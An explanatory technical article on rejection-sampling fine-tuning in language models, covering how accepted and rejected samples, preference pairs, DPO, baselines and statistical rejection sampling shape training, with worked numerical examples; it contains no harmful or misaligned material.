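# Using rejected samples alongside accepted ones in reward-guided fine-tuning

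## What are accepted and rejected samples, and how is a model trained on them?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a way to improve a language model by training it on text it has written. A developer has the model write several responses to each prompt in a set, scores them automatically and trains the model further on those that score well. These are the accepted samples. The others are the rejected samples, which the basic procedure does not use, although each took as much computation to generate as an accepted sample of the same length. Other methods train on both groups. Some take two responses to the same prompt and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Others lower the probability of bad responses directly, as reinforcement learning does.

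### Responses and their probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling program draws one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, describe a language model as a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

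Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. It is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the response. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 make a response with probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.3. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even when every token is likely, which is one reason to work with logarithms. Developers can also vary the temperature, a setting that changes the token probabilities before sampling. A high temperature flattens them and makes the text more varied, while a low temperature sharpens them and makes it more predictable.

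Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a set $\mathcal{D}$ of example responses by minimizing the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Each update makes the tokens of the examples somewhat more probable. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become less probable, but this loss doesn't specify which ones.

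### Reward models and checkers

The scores come from a reward model or from a checker. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually start from a fine-tuned language model, add a layer with a single numerical output, and train the model on pairs of responses that people have compared (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). A reward model can score translations or conversation, where no single answer is right, but it makes mistakes. The one trained in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) agreed with the human label in 75.48% of validation comparisons.

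A checker is a program that marks a response right or wrong, for instance by comparing its final answer with a known one or by running its code against tests. It usually judges the answer reliably but does not check the reasoning. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried an older technique for hard problems: showing the model the correct answer and asking for a solution that leads to it. This produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, which a checker accepts.

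### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, step by step

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the method among the most widely used and least documented in its area, and notes that it has no canonical implementation. The common core is this:

1. Choose the prompts. Reusing those of an earlier fine-tuning stage is simplest, at some risk of overfitting.
2. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the current model.
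3. Score every response with the reward model or the checker.
4. Keep the best responses, or all the correct ones.
5. Fine-tune on what remains, with the supervised loss above.
6. If desired, go back to step 2 with the improved model.

The name "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where people who can't sample from a complicated distribution sample from a simpler one and keep only the draws that pass a test. With language models, the simpler distribution is the model's own output, and the score determines which samples are kept.

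Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied the procedure, which they call RFT, to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They sampled 100 solutions per question at temperature 0.7, dropped those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 53.3 correct solutions per question but only 5.25 distinct ones, so they discarded about as many samples for being repeats as for being wrong. Fine-tuning on the remaining solutions together with the original training data raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct solutions (88.7 per question) but fewer distinct ones (2.78), and fine-tuning did not improve its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues attributed the difference to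 the variety of solutions. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on solutions pooled from several models raised its accuracy to 49.3%.

Other versions of the procedure differ mainly in step 4. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) keeps only the highest-scoring of the $K$ responses to each prompt, even if all of them are poor. When a checker assigns the scores, many responses tie for the top score. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the name RAFT for the version that keeps all the correct responses.

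Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) tested ReST on machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. ReST uses a threshold instead of a ranking. It samples one large batch, adds the original training data, and fine-tunes on everything that scores above the threshold. It then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the same batch, so that each pass uses fewer and better examples. The thresholds might be 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a German–English benchmark, the average reward out of 100 rose from 70.9 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one batch and four passes, and to 83.1 after a second batch and three more passes. Singh and colleagues later simplified ReST for problems where a checker scores every sample 0 or 1, so raising the threshold has no effect. Their variant keeps the correct samples and restarts each round from the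 original pre-trained model. Restarting gave about the same results on the training task as continuing from the previous round, and much better results on other tasks.

Best-of-$N$ selection generates $N$ responses to every user query, returns the one with the highest score, and leaves the model unchanged. RAFT can be understood as training a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-$K$ selection would have picked. Training and selection can also be combined. Using best-of-$N$ selection, Gulcehre and colleagues found that their best ReST model with fewer than 10 samples matched the supervised model with 200.

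A developer must also decide whether responses compete within a prompt or across the whole pool. Lambert illustrates the choice with invented rewards for five prompts and four responses to each:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
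| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Picking the best response to each prompt gives one training example per row. Picking the best five responses overall gives two for prompt 3 and none for prompt 5. Selecting across the whole pool therefore fills more of the training set with prompts on which the model already scores well.

### How much the filter discards

The share of responses discarded as wrong can be large, and it varies with the problem set. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. On 3,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 8,059 of the 24,000 responses were wrong, or 34%. On 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, which ranges from school exercises to olympiad questions, 20,765 of the 32,000 responses were wrong, or 65%.

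The pass rate $p$ is the probability that one sample from the policy is accepted on a given prompt. Averaged over problems, it was about 0.66 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, though such averages can hide a wide spread. On a problem with $p = 0.1$, eight independent samples have a $1-(1-p)^8$, or 57%, chance of including at least one correct answer. Otherwise, the problem drops out of the training set. A related measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. A model can improve on pass@1 without improving on pass@100, by becoming more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

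Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different tokens or responses. For whole responses to a prompt $x$, it is $-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the model always gives the same response, so further sampling produces no new responses to accept or reject.

Which model wrote the samples also matters. On-policy samples come from the current version of the model being trained, while off-policy samples come from an older version or a different model. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the candidates, so they are off-policy from the start. The model's own samples also become off-policy as training changes the model. Xiong and colleagues collect responses to 1,024 prompts at a time and update the model in mini-batches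 of 512, so the model has already changed by the time it trains on the later mini-batches.

Filtering is still used alongside more elaborate training. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), by a team at Tencent, describes a vision-language model for robots and other physical agents that was trained with rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage produces a model that reasons well, which then writes four candidate solutions per query. The team filters these by checking the final answer, having a language model grade the reasoning, and favoring queries on which the surviving candidates agree. About one million examples remain, which the team mixes with examples that give only an answer. It fine-tunes the earlier pre-trained checkpoint on this mixture, because the reinforcement-learned model would carry over a narrow range of outputs. The second stage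 of reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model.

### Reward minus distance from the starting model

Plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no term that limits how far the model drifts from where it began. The standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback does:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big]$$

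The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

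For each prompt the best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For one prompt, the objective equals $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi^*] + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi_\theta$. The first is at most zero, and equals zero only when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

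The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a common one with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0, and a rare one with reference probability 0.2 and reward 1. The optimal policy gives the rare response a probability of 0.22 at $\beta = 10$, 0.40 at $\beta = 1$, and 0.93 at $\beta = 0.25$. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, for every positive $\beta$.

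Filtering with a checker corresponds to the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. If correct responses have reward 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimum in this limit is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If a developer samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and keeps every correct response, the accepted samples follow exactly this distribution. Singh and colleagues derive the same target distribution using the expectation-maximization algorithm.

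### Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

The closed form is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets round the difficulty with preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The Bradley–Terry model links such comparisons to rewards:

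$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$. It is 50% when the two rewards are equal and 73% when the reward for $y_w$ is one point higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

DPO exploits that last property. Solving the closed form for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and let $h_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which a response's log-probability under the policy exceeds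 its log-probability under the reference. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a set of pairs then means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $h_\theta$ for the preferred response rises relative to $h_\theta$ for the other. The practical advantage, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), is that training needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop.

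The gradient of the loss has one part that raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and another that lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The second part, a negative gradient, has no counterpart in supervised fine-tuning. The same weight multiplies both parts, and it is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

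### Two meanings of "rejected"

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a rejected sample is one that failed a test, while in work on preferences it is the response in a pair that was judged worse. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, labels the two responses in each pair "chosen" and "rejected". In an example that Dong and colleagues reproduce, a user wants a girlfriend to cook more often. The chosen reply suggests showing appreciation for her cooking, and the rejected one asks whether the user has considered working towards more harmonious interactions. The rejected reply is vaguer, but it did not fail any test. Yuan and colleagues use "rejection samples" to mean the solutions that passed the filter.

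The two meanings agree when a checker supplies the labels and each pair joins a right answer to a wrong one, but they can differ when rewards are graded. For prompt 3 in the table above, a filter that accepts everything over 0.6 passes the responses with rewards 0.9 and 0.7. If those two are paired, however, the 0.7 response is the rejected one, and DPO pushes against it. The responses with rewards 0.4 and 0.3 both fail the filter, but if they are paired, the 0.4 response is the preferred one, and DPO pushes in its favour.

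## What does training only on accepted samples leave out?

When a model trains on its own fresh samples, lowering the probability of the rejected ones moves it, on average, in the same direction as raising the probability of the accepted ones. Training only on accepted samples therefore loses less than the amount of discarded text would suggest. The loss appears when there are few samples, when the model almost never solves a prompt, or when training reuses the same samples many times.

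### Why the two groups agree on average

The score of a response is the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises its log-probability fastest. Supervised fine-tuning moves the parameters along the scores of its examples. If those examples are an unfiltered batch of the model's own samples, the scores cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

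A model that imitates everything it writes gets no systematic push in any direction. Only the selection of samples supplies one.

Now split the average into two parts. Let $g_+$ be the mean score of the accepted samples and $g_-$ the mean score of the rejected ones. Since the policy produces an accepted sample with probability $p$,

$$p\,g_+ + (1-p)\,g_- = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_- = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,g_+$$

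The two means point in opposite directions, so moving against $g_-$ is moving along $g_+$. They are equally long at $p = 0.5$, but the rejected mean is four times as long as the accepted mean at $p = 0.8$ and one ninth as long at $p = 0.1$. A failure therefore carries a stronger average signal on an easy prompt, where failures are unusual, than on a hard one, where it carries little.

### Four answers to one question

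In a small example, a policy has four possible answers to a prompt and one adjustable number, a logit, for each. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Answers A and B are right, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. Answers C and D are wrong, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, so the probability of a right answer is $p = 0.8$. The score of an answer is the vector with 1 in that answer's position and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of the four probabilities.

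A makes up three quarters of the accepted samples, whose mean score is (0.15, 0.05, −0.15, −0.05). C makes up three quarters of the rejected samples, whose mean score is (−0.6, −0.2, 0.6, 0.2). This is −4 times the accepted mean, consistent with the formula.

Updates from single samples are less regular. The table gives the logit update from each possible sample and the probabilities after a step of 0.1 times that update, rounded to three decimal places.

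| Update | Logit update (A, B, C, D) | A | B | C | D | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.800 |
| Imitate one A | (0.4, −0.2, −0.15, −0.05) | 0.613 | 0.193 | 0.145 | 0.049 | 0.806 |
| Imitate one B | (−0.6, 0.8, −0.15, −0.05) | 0.577 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.051 | 0.798 |
| Push down one C | (0.6, 0.2, −0.85, 0.05) | 0.619 | 0.198 | 0.134 | 0.049 | 0.817 |
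| Push down one D | (0.6, 0.2, 0.15, −0.95) | 0.613 | 0.196 | 0.147 | 0.044 | 0.810 |

Of the four answers, A and B are right and C and D are wrong. Training the model to imitate A makes B less likely. Training it to imitate B lowers the pass rate, because A loses more probability than B gains. Training it against C raises the logits of A, B and D, but raises A's the most. Because probabilities depend on the differences between logits, A becomes more likely and the other three answers become less likely.

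B also loses a little probability under the exact average update, which has no sampling noise, because A's logit rises three times as fast. Following this gradient therefore narrows the model somewhat towards the most likely answer, whichever group of samples is used to compute it. In practice, Xiong and colleagues measured a rapid fall in entropy when a model trained on accepted samples alone. If the model instead trains on the accepted samples from a single large batch generated by the starting model until the loss stops falling, it ends at 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which preserves their original ratio.

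### The number of accepted samples kept per prompt

The gradient of the pass rate follows from the same rule for logarithms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{y\ \text{accepted}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = p\,g_+, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = g_+$$

If a developer samples $n$ responses per prompt and keeps every accepted one, a prompt with pass rate $p$ contributes $np$ examples on average. Their summed scores average $np\,g_+$, so training follows the gradient of $p$. If the developer instead keeps the same number of accepted samples from each prompt, each prompt's average contribution is proportional to $g_+$, and training follows the gradient of $\log p$. This gradient is 10 times the gradient of $p$ when $p = 0.1$, but only 1.25 times when $p = 0.8$.

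*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) points out that to follow $\log p$ exactly, a developer must keep sampling until they have the required number of correct answers. The usual shortcut is to draw $n$ samples, average the scores of the successes, and skip the prompt if there are none. The mean update is then $[1-(1-p)^n]\,g_+$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method is called MaxRL, proves that this is the gradient of pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@$n$/$n$. At $p = 0.1$ and $n = 8$, the factor multiplying $g_+$ is 0.57, compared with 1 for $\log p$ and 0.1 for $p$. *ANCORA* (2026), a self-play method for reasoning problems, uses the same estimator. With this estimator, a lone success among eight samples counts eight times as much as it would if the sum were divided by eight.

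Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer the logarithm of the pass rate to the pass rate itself, because a policy that always answers correctly maximizes both. They compared the dispute to the one between two standard losses for classification. They allowed that the path to the optimum could differ, and it differed a great deal in the MaxRL experiments. A small transformer trained on a million mazes did better using MaxRL with 4 samples per maze than using a standard method that follows $p$ with 128. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained on the same problems for up to 50 epochs. The standard method peaked after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook it after about 30. All these runs used rejected samples to reduce noise, so they compare ways of weighting prompts and do not test whether rejected samples help.

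Raising the probability of one accepted sample and lowering that of one rejected sample, with equal weight, gives an average update of $g_+ - g_-$. Since $g_-$ is the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, this difference equals $\nabla_\theta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the gradient of the log-odds of success. The first step of DPO has this form if both responses are fresh samples and a checker labels them, because every pair starts with the same weight.

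### What the filter loses

Training only on accepted samples makes the estimate of the average update less precise. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward before multiplying it by the score. With rewards of 1 and 0, an accepted sample then has weight $1-b$ and a rejected one has weight $-b$. Filtering sets $b = 0$, which gives rejected samples no weight. Because scores average to zero, a baseline that does not depend on the sample itself leaves the average update unchanged. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the mean square of the weight is smallest when $b = p$, the probability that a sample is accepted.

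In the four-answer example, the variance of a one-sample estimate of $\nabla p$, summed over the four logits, is 0.308 with the filter and 0.132 with a baseline of 0.8, so the filter needs about 2.3 times as many samples for the same precision. When the baseline $b$ equals $p$, rejected samples contribute a share $p$ of the average update, so here the 20% of samples that are wrong contribute 80% of it. In the MaxRL experiments with language models, subtracting the average score of all the samples also generally lowered the variance, especially when there were few samples, although no theorem guarantees this.

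Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, reaches the opposite conclusion for prompts with a single right answer. All accepted samples are then identical and have the same score, which points along the gradient of $p$, so only their number varies from batch to batch. The rejected samples differ from one another and add noise in other directions. Osband tested a rule that skips every sample with a below-average reward, using a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that had to reverse a sequence of tokens, a task with only one right output. The rule outperformed the standard policy gradient by more than an order of magnitude for the same number of samples. A mathematics problem may also have one right answer, but many different solutions lead to it, and their scores differ as those of A and B do. Whether the accepted or the rejected samples add more noise then depends on how varied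 the right and the wrong solutions are.

Filtering can also erase the pass rate. If a developer keeps one accepted sample per prompt, a prompt that the model solved once in eight attempts looks the same in the training set as one that it solved eight times. Developers need the pass rate to compute a good baseline or to give hard prompts more weight, but they can recover it from a count of the failures without keeping the text.

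Training only on accepted samples leaves out the text of the failures, which shows how wrong responses differ from right ones. A solution with one arithmetic slip may share nearly all its tokens with a correct one, and the imitation loss has no term that separates them. Labels on whole responses are a crude guide to the difference, since a wrong answer can contain useful steps.

Finally, the filter drops every prompt with no accepted sample. With eight samples per prompt, the chance of this is 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, it is still 53% with 64 samples. Subtracting the group's average reward still gives no update for such a prompt, because every reward is 0 and so is the average. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) argues that the gradient of the likelihood contains a term for wrong answers that remains when all the answers are wrong. Its method gives wrong answers different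 rewards according to how confident the model was in them, so a group of wrong answers still produces an update.

The score identity supports the objection in principle, since the rejected mean always points away from improvement. But on hard prompts that mean is tiny compared with the noise. In Osband's single-answer setting, with a baseline that does not shrink with $p$, the estimated direction is close to random unless the number of samples is well above $1/p^2$, which is 100 at $p = 0.1$ and 10,000 at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0$ the rejected mean is zero. Practitioners have mostly left these prompts out. The MaxRL implementation skips them because doing so improved performance, and Xiong and colleagues found that training on them could do significant harm.

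### Where the equivalence breaks

The identity holds for samples from the current policy. After a few updates, the batch comes from an older policy, and the scores no longer average to zero. If each sample is given the importance weight $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that generated it, the weighted scores average to zero again.

For a long response, however, the weight is a product of hundreds of ratios and can range over several orders of magnitude, so developers usually clip or truncate it. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the correction then fails, because adding the same constant to every reward changes the average update. Rewards of 1 and 0, which ignore failures, and rewards of 1 and −1, which make them less likely, then move the model in different directions on average. Subtracting the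 group's average reward removes the effect of the constant if the weights apply to whole responses. If they apply token by token, the developer generally has to center the scores as well to avoid a bias. The problem can also affect fresh samples, because training systems often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different token probabilities even with identical parameters.

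Accepted and rejected samples also have different effects when a model trains on them repeatedly. Imitation converges to the distribution of the accepted samples, but lowering the probability of a fixed set of rejected samples has no such endpoint, which is one reason old rejected samples can damage a model.

In the four-answer example each answer has its own logit, but in a real network all responses share the same parameters, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probability of similar ones. The identity still holds on average over every response the policy could give, but an update from a handful of samples has these side effects. Imitating a right solution may make a similar wrong one more likely, including one that was not in the batch or that the filter discarded.

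### Where negative gradients helped in 2024

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the separate effects of using fresh samples and using a negative gradient. They also varied how far the best responses were from what the starting model usually wrote.

The simplest problem was a bandit, a task with a single decision and an immediate reward. Each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function peaked at tokens the starting policy was unlikely to produce, and another peaked roughly at its most likely tokens. The other problems involved fine-tuning language models on artificial rewards for length. "Min Length" rewarded shorter responses, so the ideal response was one the starting model hardly ever gave. "Mode Length" rewarded responses close to the average length in the data, 203. "Skew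 Length" also rewarded short responses, but 95% of its preference data was truncated text, unlike the model's own output.

Among methods that trained on a fixed dataset, DPO clearly beat imitation of the preferred responses on Min Length and Skew Length, and the two performed about equally on Mode Length. Tajwar and colleagues tested the negative gradient most directly in the bandit. They took offline best-of-$N$, which imitates the best responses in a fixed dataset, and added only a term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred ones. The new version did significantly better with both reward functions and closed the gap to IPO, a contrastive loss related to DPO. However, in a one-token version of the bandit, with the reward peak near the starting policy, best-of-$N$ beat IPO.

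The table also shows what fresh samples contributed on the problems with distant optima. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm with negative terms. Reward-weighted regression is a soft form of filtering that imitates every sample, with a positive weight that grows with the sample's reward. Higher values are better for the bandit, and shorter lengths are better for the two length problems.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
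|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | no | yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Reward-weighted regression | yes | no | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| DPO or IPO on fresh pairs | yes | yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Contrastive training on fresh pairs performed best or tied for best in every case. It converged in 0.4 hours on each length problem, compared with 15.5 hours for reward-weighted regression. PPO and reward-weighted regression tied on Skew Length, so the negative gradient does not explain all of the results. The runs also varied widely, with a reported spread of 36.7 around the length of 65.5 and 14.0 around the length of 11.8.

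On ordinary preference data, with models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, DPO again improved the reward more than imitation did. Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses in held-out pairs. Imitating only the preferred responses raised both probabilities, and the margin between them largely shrank to zero. DPO widened the margin, although with the smaller model the probabilities of both responses fell.

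### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Tajwar and colleagues explained the pattern with the two directions of the KL divergence between a target distribution $q$ and the policy $\pi$. Imitating good samples from a fixed dataset minimizes the forward divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[q\,\|\,\pi]$, which becomes large wherever $q$ has probability and $\pi$ has almost none. The policy therefore has to spread over all the good responses, which is called mode-covering behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,q]$, with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ as the target. This divergence is large when the policy puts probability where $q$ has little, but it can stay small when the policy concentrates on some of the good responses and neglects others, which is called mode-seeking behaviour.

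For a policy with one logit per response, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of response $y$ by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,[q(y) - \pi(y)], \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,\pi(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} + D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,q]\right]$$

Suppose two good responses each have a target probability of 0.45 and a bad one has 0.10, while the policy now gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The forward update is $\eta$ times (0.15, 0.35, −0.50), which raises the rarer good response most. The reverse update is $\eta$ times (0.36, 0.23, −0.59), which raises the more common good response most and lowers the bad one faster than the forward update does. If the policy can represent the target, both updates eventually reach it. The difference matters when training stops early, as it usually does to prevent overfitting.

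Contrastive losses such as DPO do not minimize the reverse divergence, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that their negative gradients have a similar effect. Probability taken from a dispreferred response goes disproportionately to responses the policy already favours, as in the four-answer example, where A gained all the probability that C lost. This account fits the experiments. Moving probability quickly helps when the starting model rarely produces the best responses, but when those responses are already common, imitation has little left to change and does about as well.

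The theory supports negative gradients less strongly than the experiments do. The theorem about contrastive losses shows that there are always some pairs for which a negative gradient widens the margin at least as much as imitation does, but not that any rejected sample will work. Tajwar and colleagues also gave no statistical guarantee, and only conjectured that negative gradients help by giving a less noisy signal. The effect also depends on which answer the policy favours. If A were wrong, pushing down one sampled C would still move the freed probability to A, and training would have to sample A and push it down too before a right answer gained probability.

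## How does statistical rejection sampling optimization build its preference pairs?

Whether a negative gradient helps depends on which responses the pairs contain. Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) draws both members of every pair from an estimate of the optimal policy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, presented it as an improvement on DPO and on SLiC, an older contrastive method. In their experiments it had five steps:

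1. Train a reward model on human comparisons.
2. Have the fine-tuned starting model write 64 responses to each prompt.
3. Score the 64 candidates and cut them to 8 with a random acceptance rule.
4. Join the 8 into 4 pairs and let the reward model label the better response in each.
5. Train the policy on the labelled pairs with a contrastive loss.

### The case for sampling from the optimal policy

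The original DPO experiments used existing datasets of human comparisons between responses written by a mixture of other models. SLiC could also use pairs sampled from the fine-tuned starting model. Liu and colleagues argued that neither source was right. They treated the task as estimating a distribution, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalized objective, and argued that a maximum-likelihood estimate of $\pi^*$ requires labelled pairs sampled from $\pi^*$. A later survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), repeats this as a theoretical requirement.

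RSO cannot sample from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ directly because the true reward is unknown, so it puts the reward model's score into the closed-form expression for $\pi^*$ and samples from the resulting policy. Liu and colleagues also thought an explicit reward model was useful in itself, since comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one.

### Turning comparisons into scores

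The reward model was T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. Its input was a prompt followed by two responses labelled A and B, and its output was one of the two letters. The probability of "A" was its estimate $\rho(x, y_1, y_2)$ of the chance that the first response is better. The developers randomly swapped the order of responses during training so the model would not learn to favour one position. The model's choice matched the human label in 73.2% of validation comparisons between summaries and 69.8% of those between assistant replies.

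The closed form needs a score for each single response. Liu and colleagues obtained one by comparing every candidate with the same baseline response $y_b$, a random sample from the starting model, and setting the baseline's reward to zero. Solving the Bradley–Terry model for the candidate's reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\rho(x,y,y_b)}{1-\rho(x,y,y_b)}$$

For example, a candidate with an 88% chance of beating the baseline scores 2. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, changing the baseline would shift all the scores by the same amount and leave the gaps between them unchanged. When a neural network compares the texts, the gaps may change with the baseline.

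### The acceptance rule

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model and $\hat\pi$ the estimated optimal policy. Dividing the closed form by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

$$\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Statistical rejection sampling draws a response from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and accepts it with a probability proportional to this ratio. To keep the probability at or below one, the procedure divides the ratio by its largest value, $M = e^{\,r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels:

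$$\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

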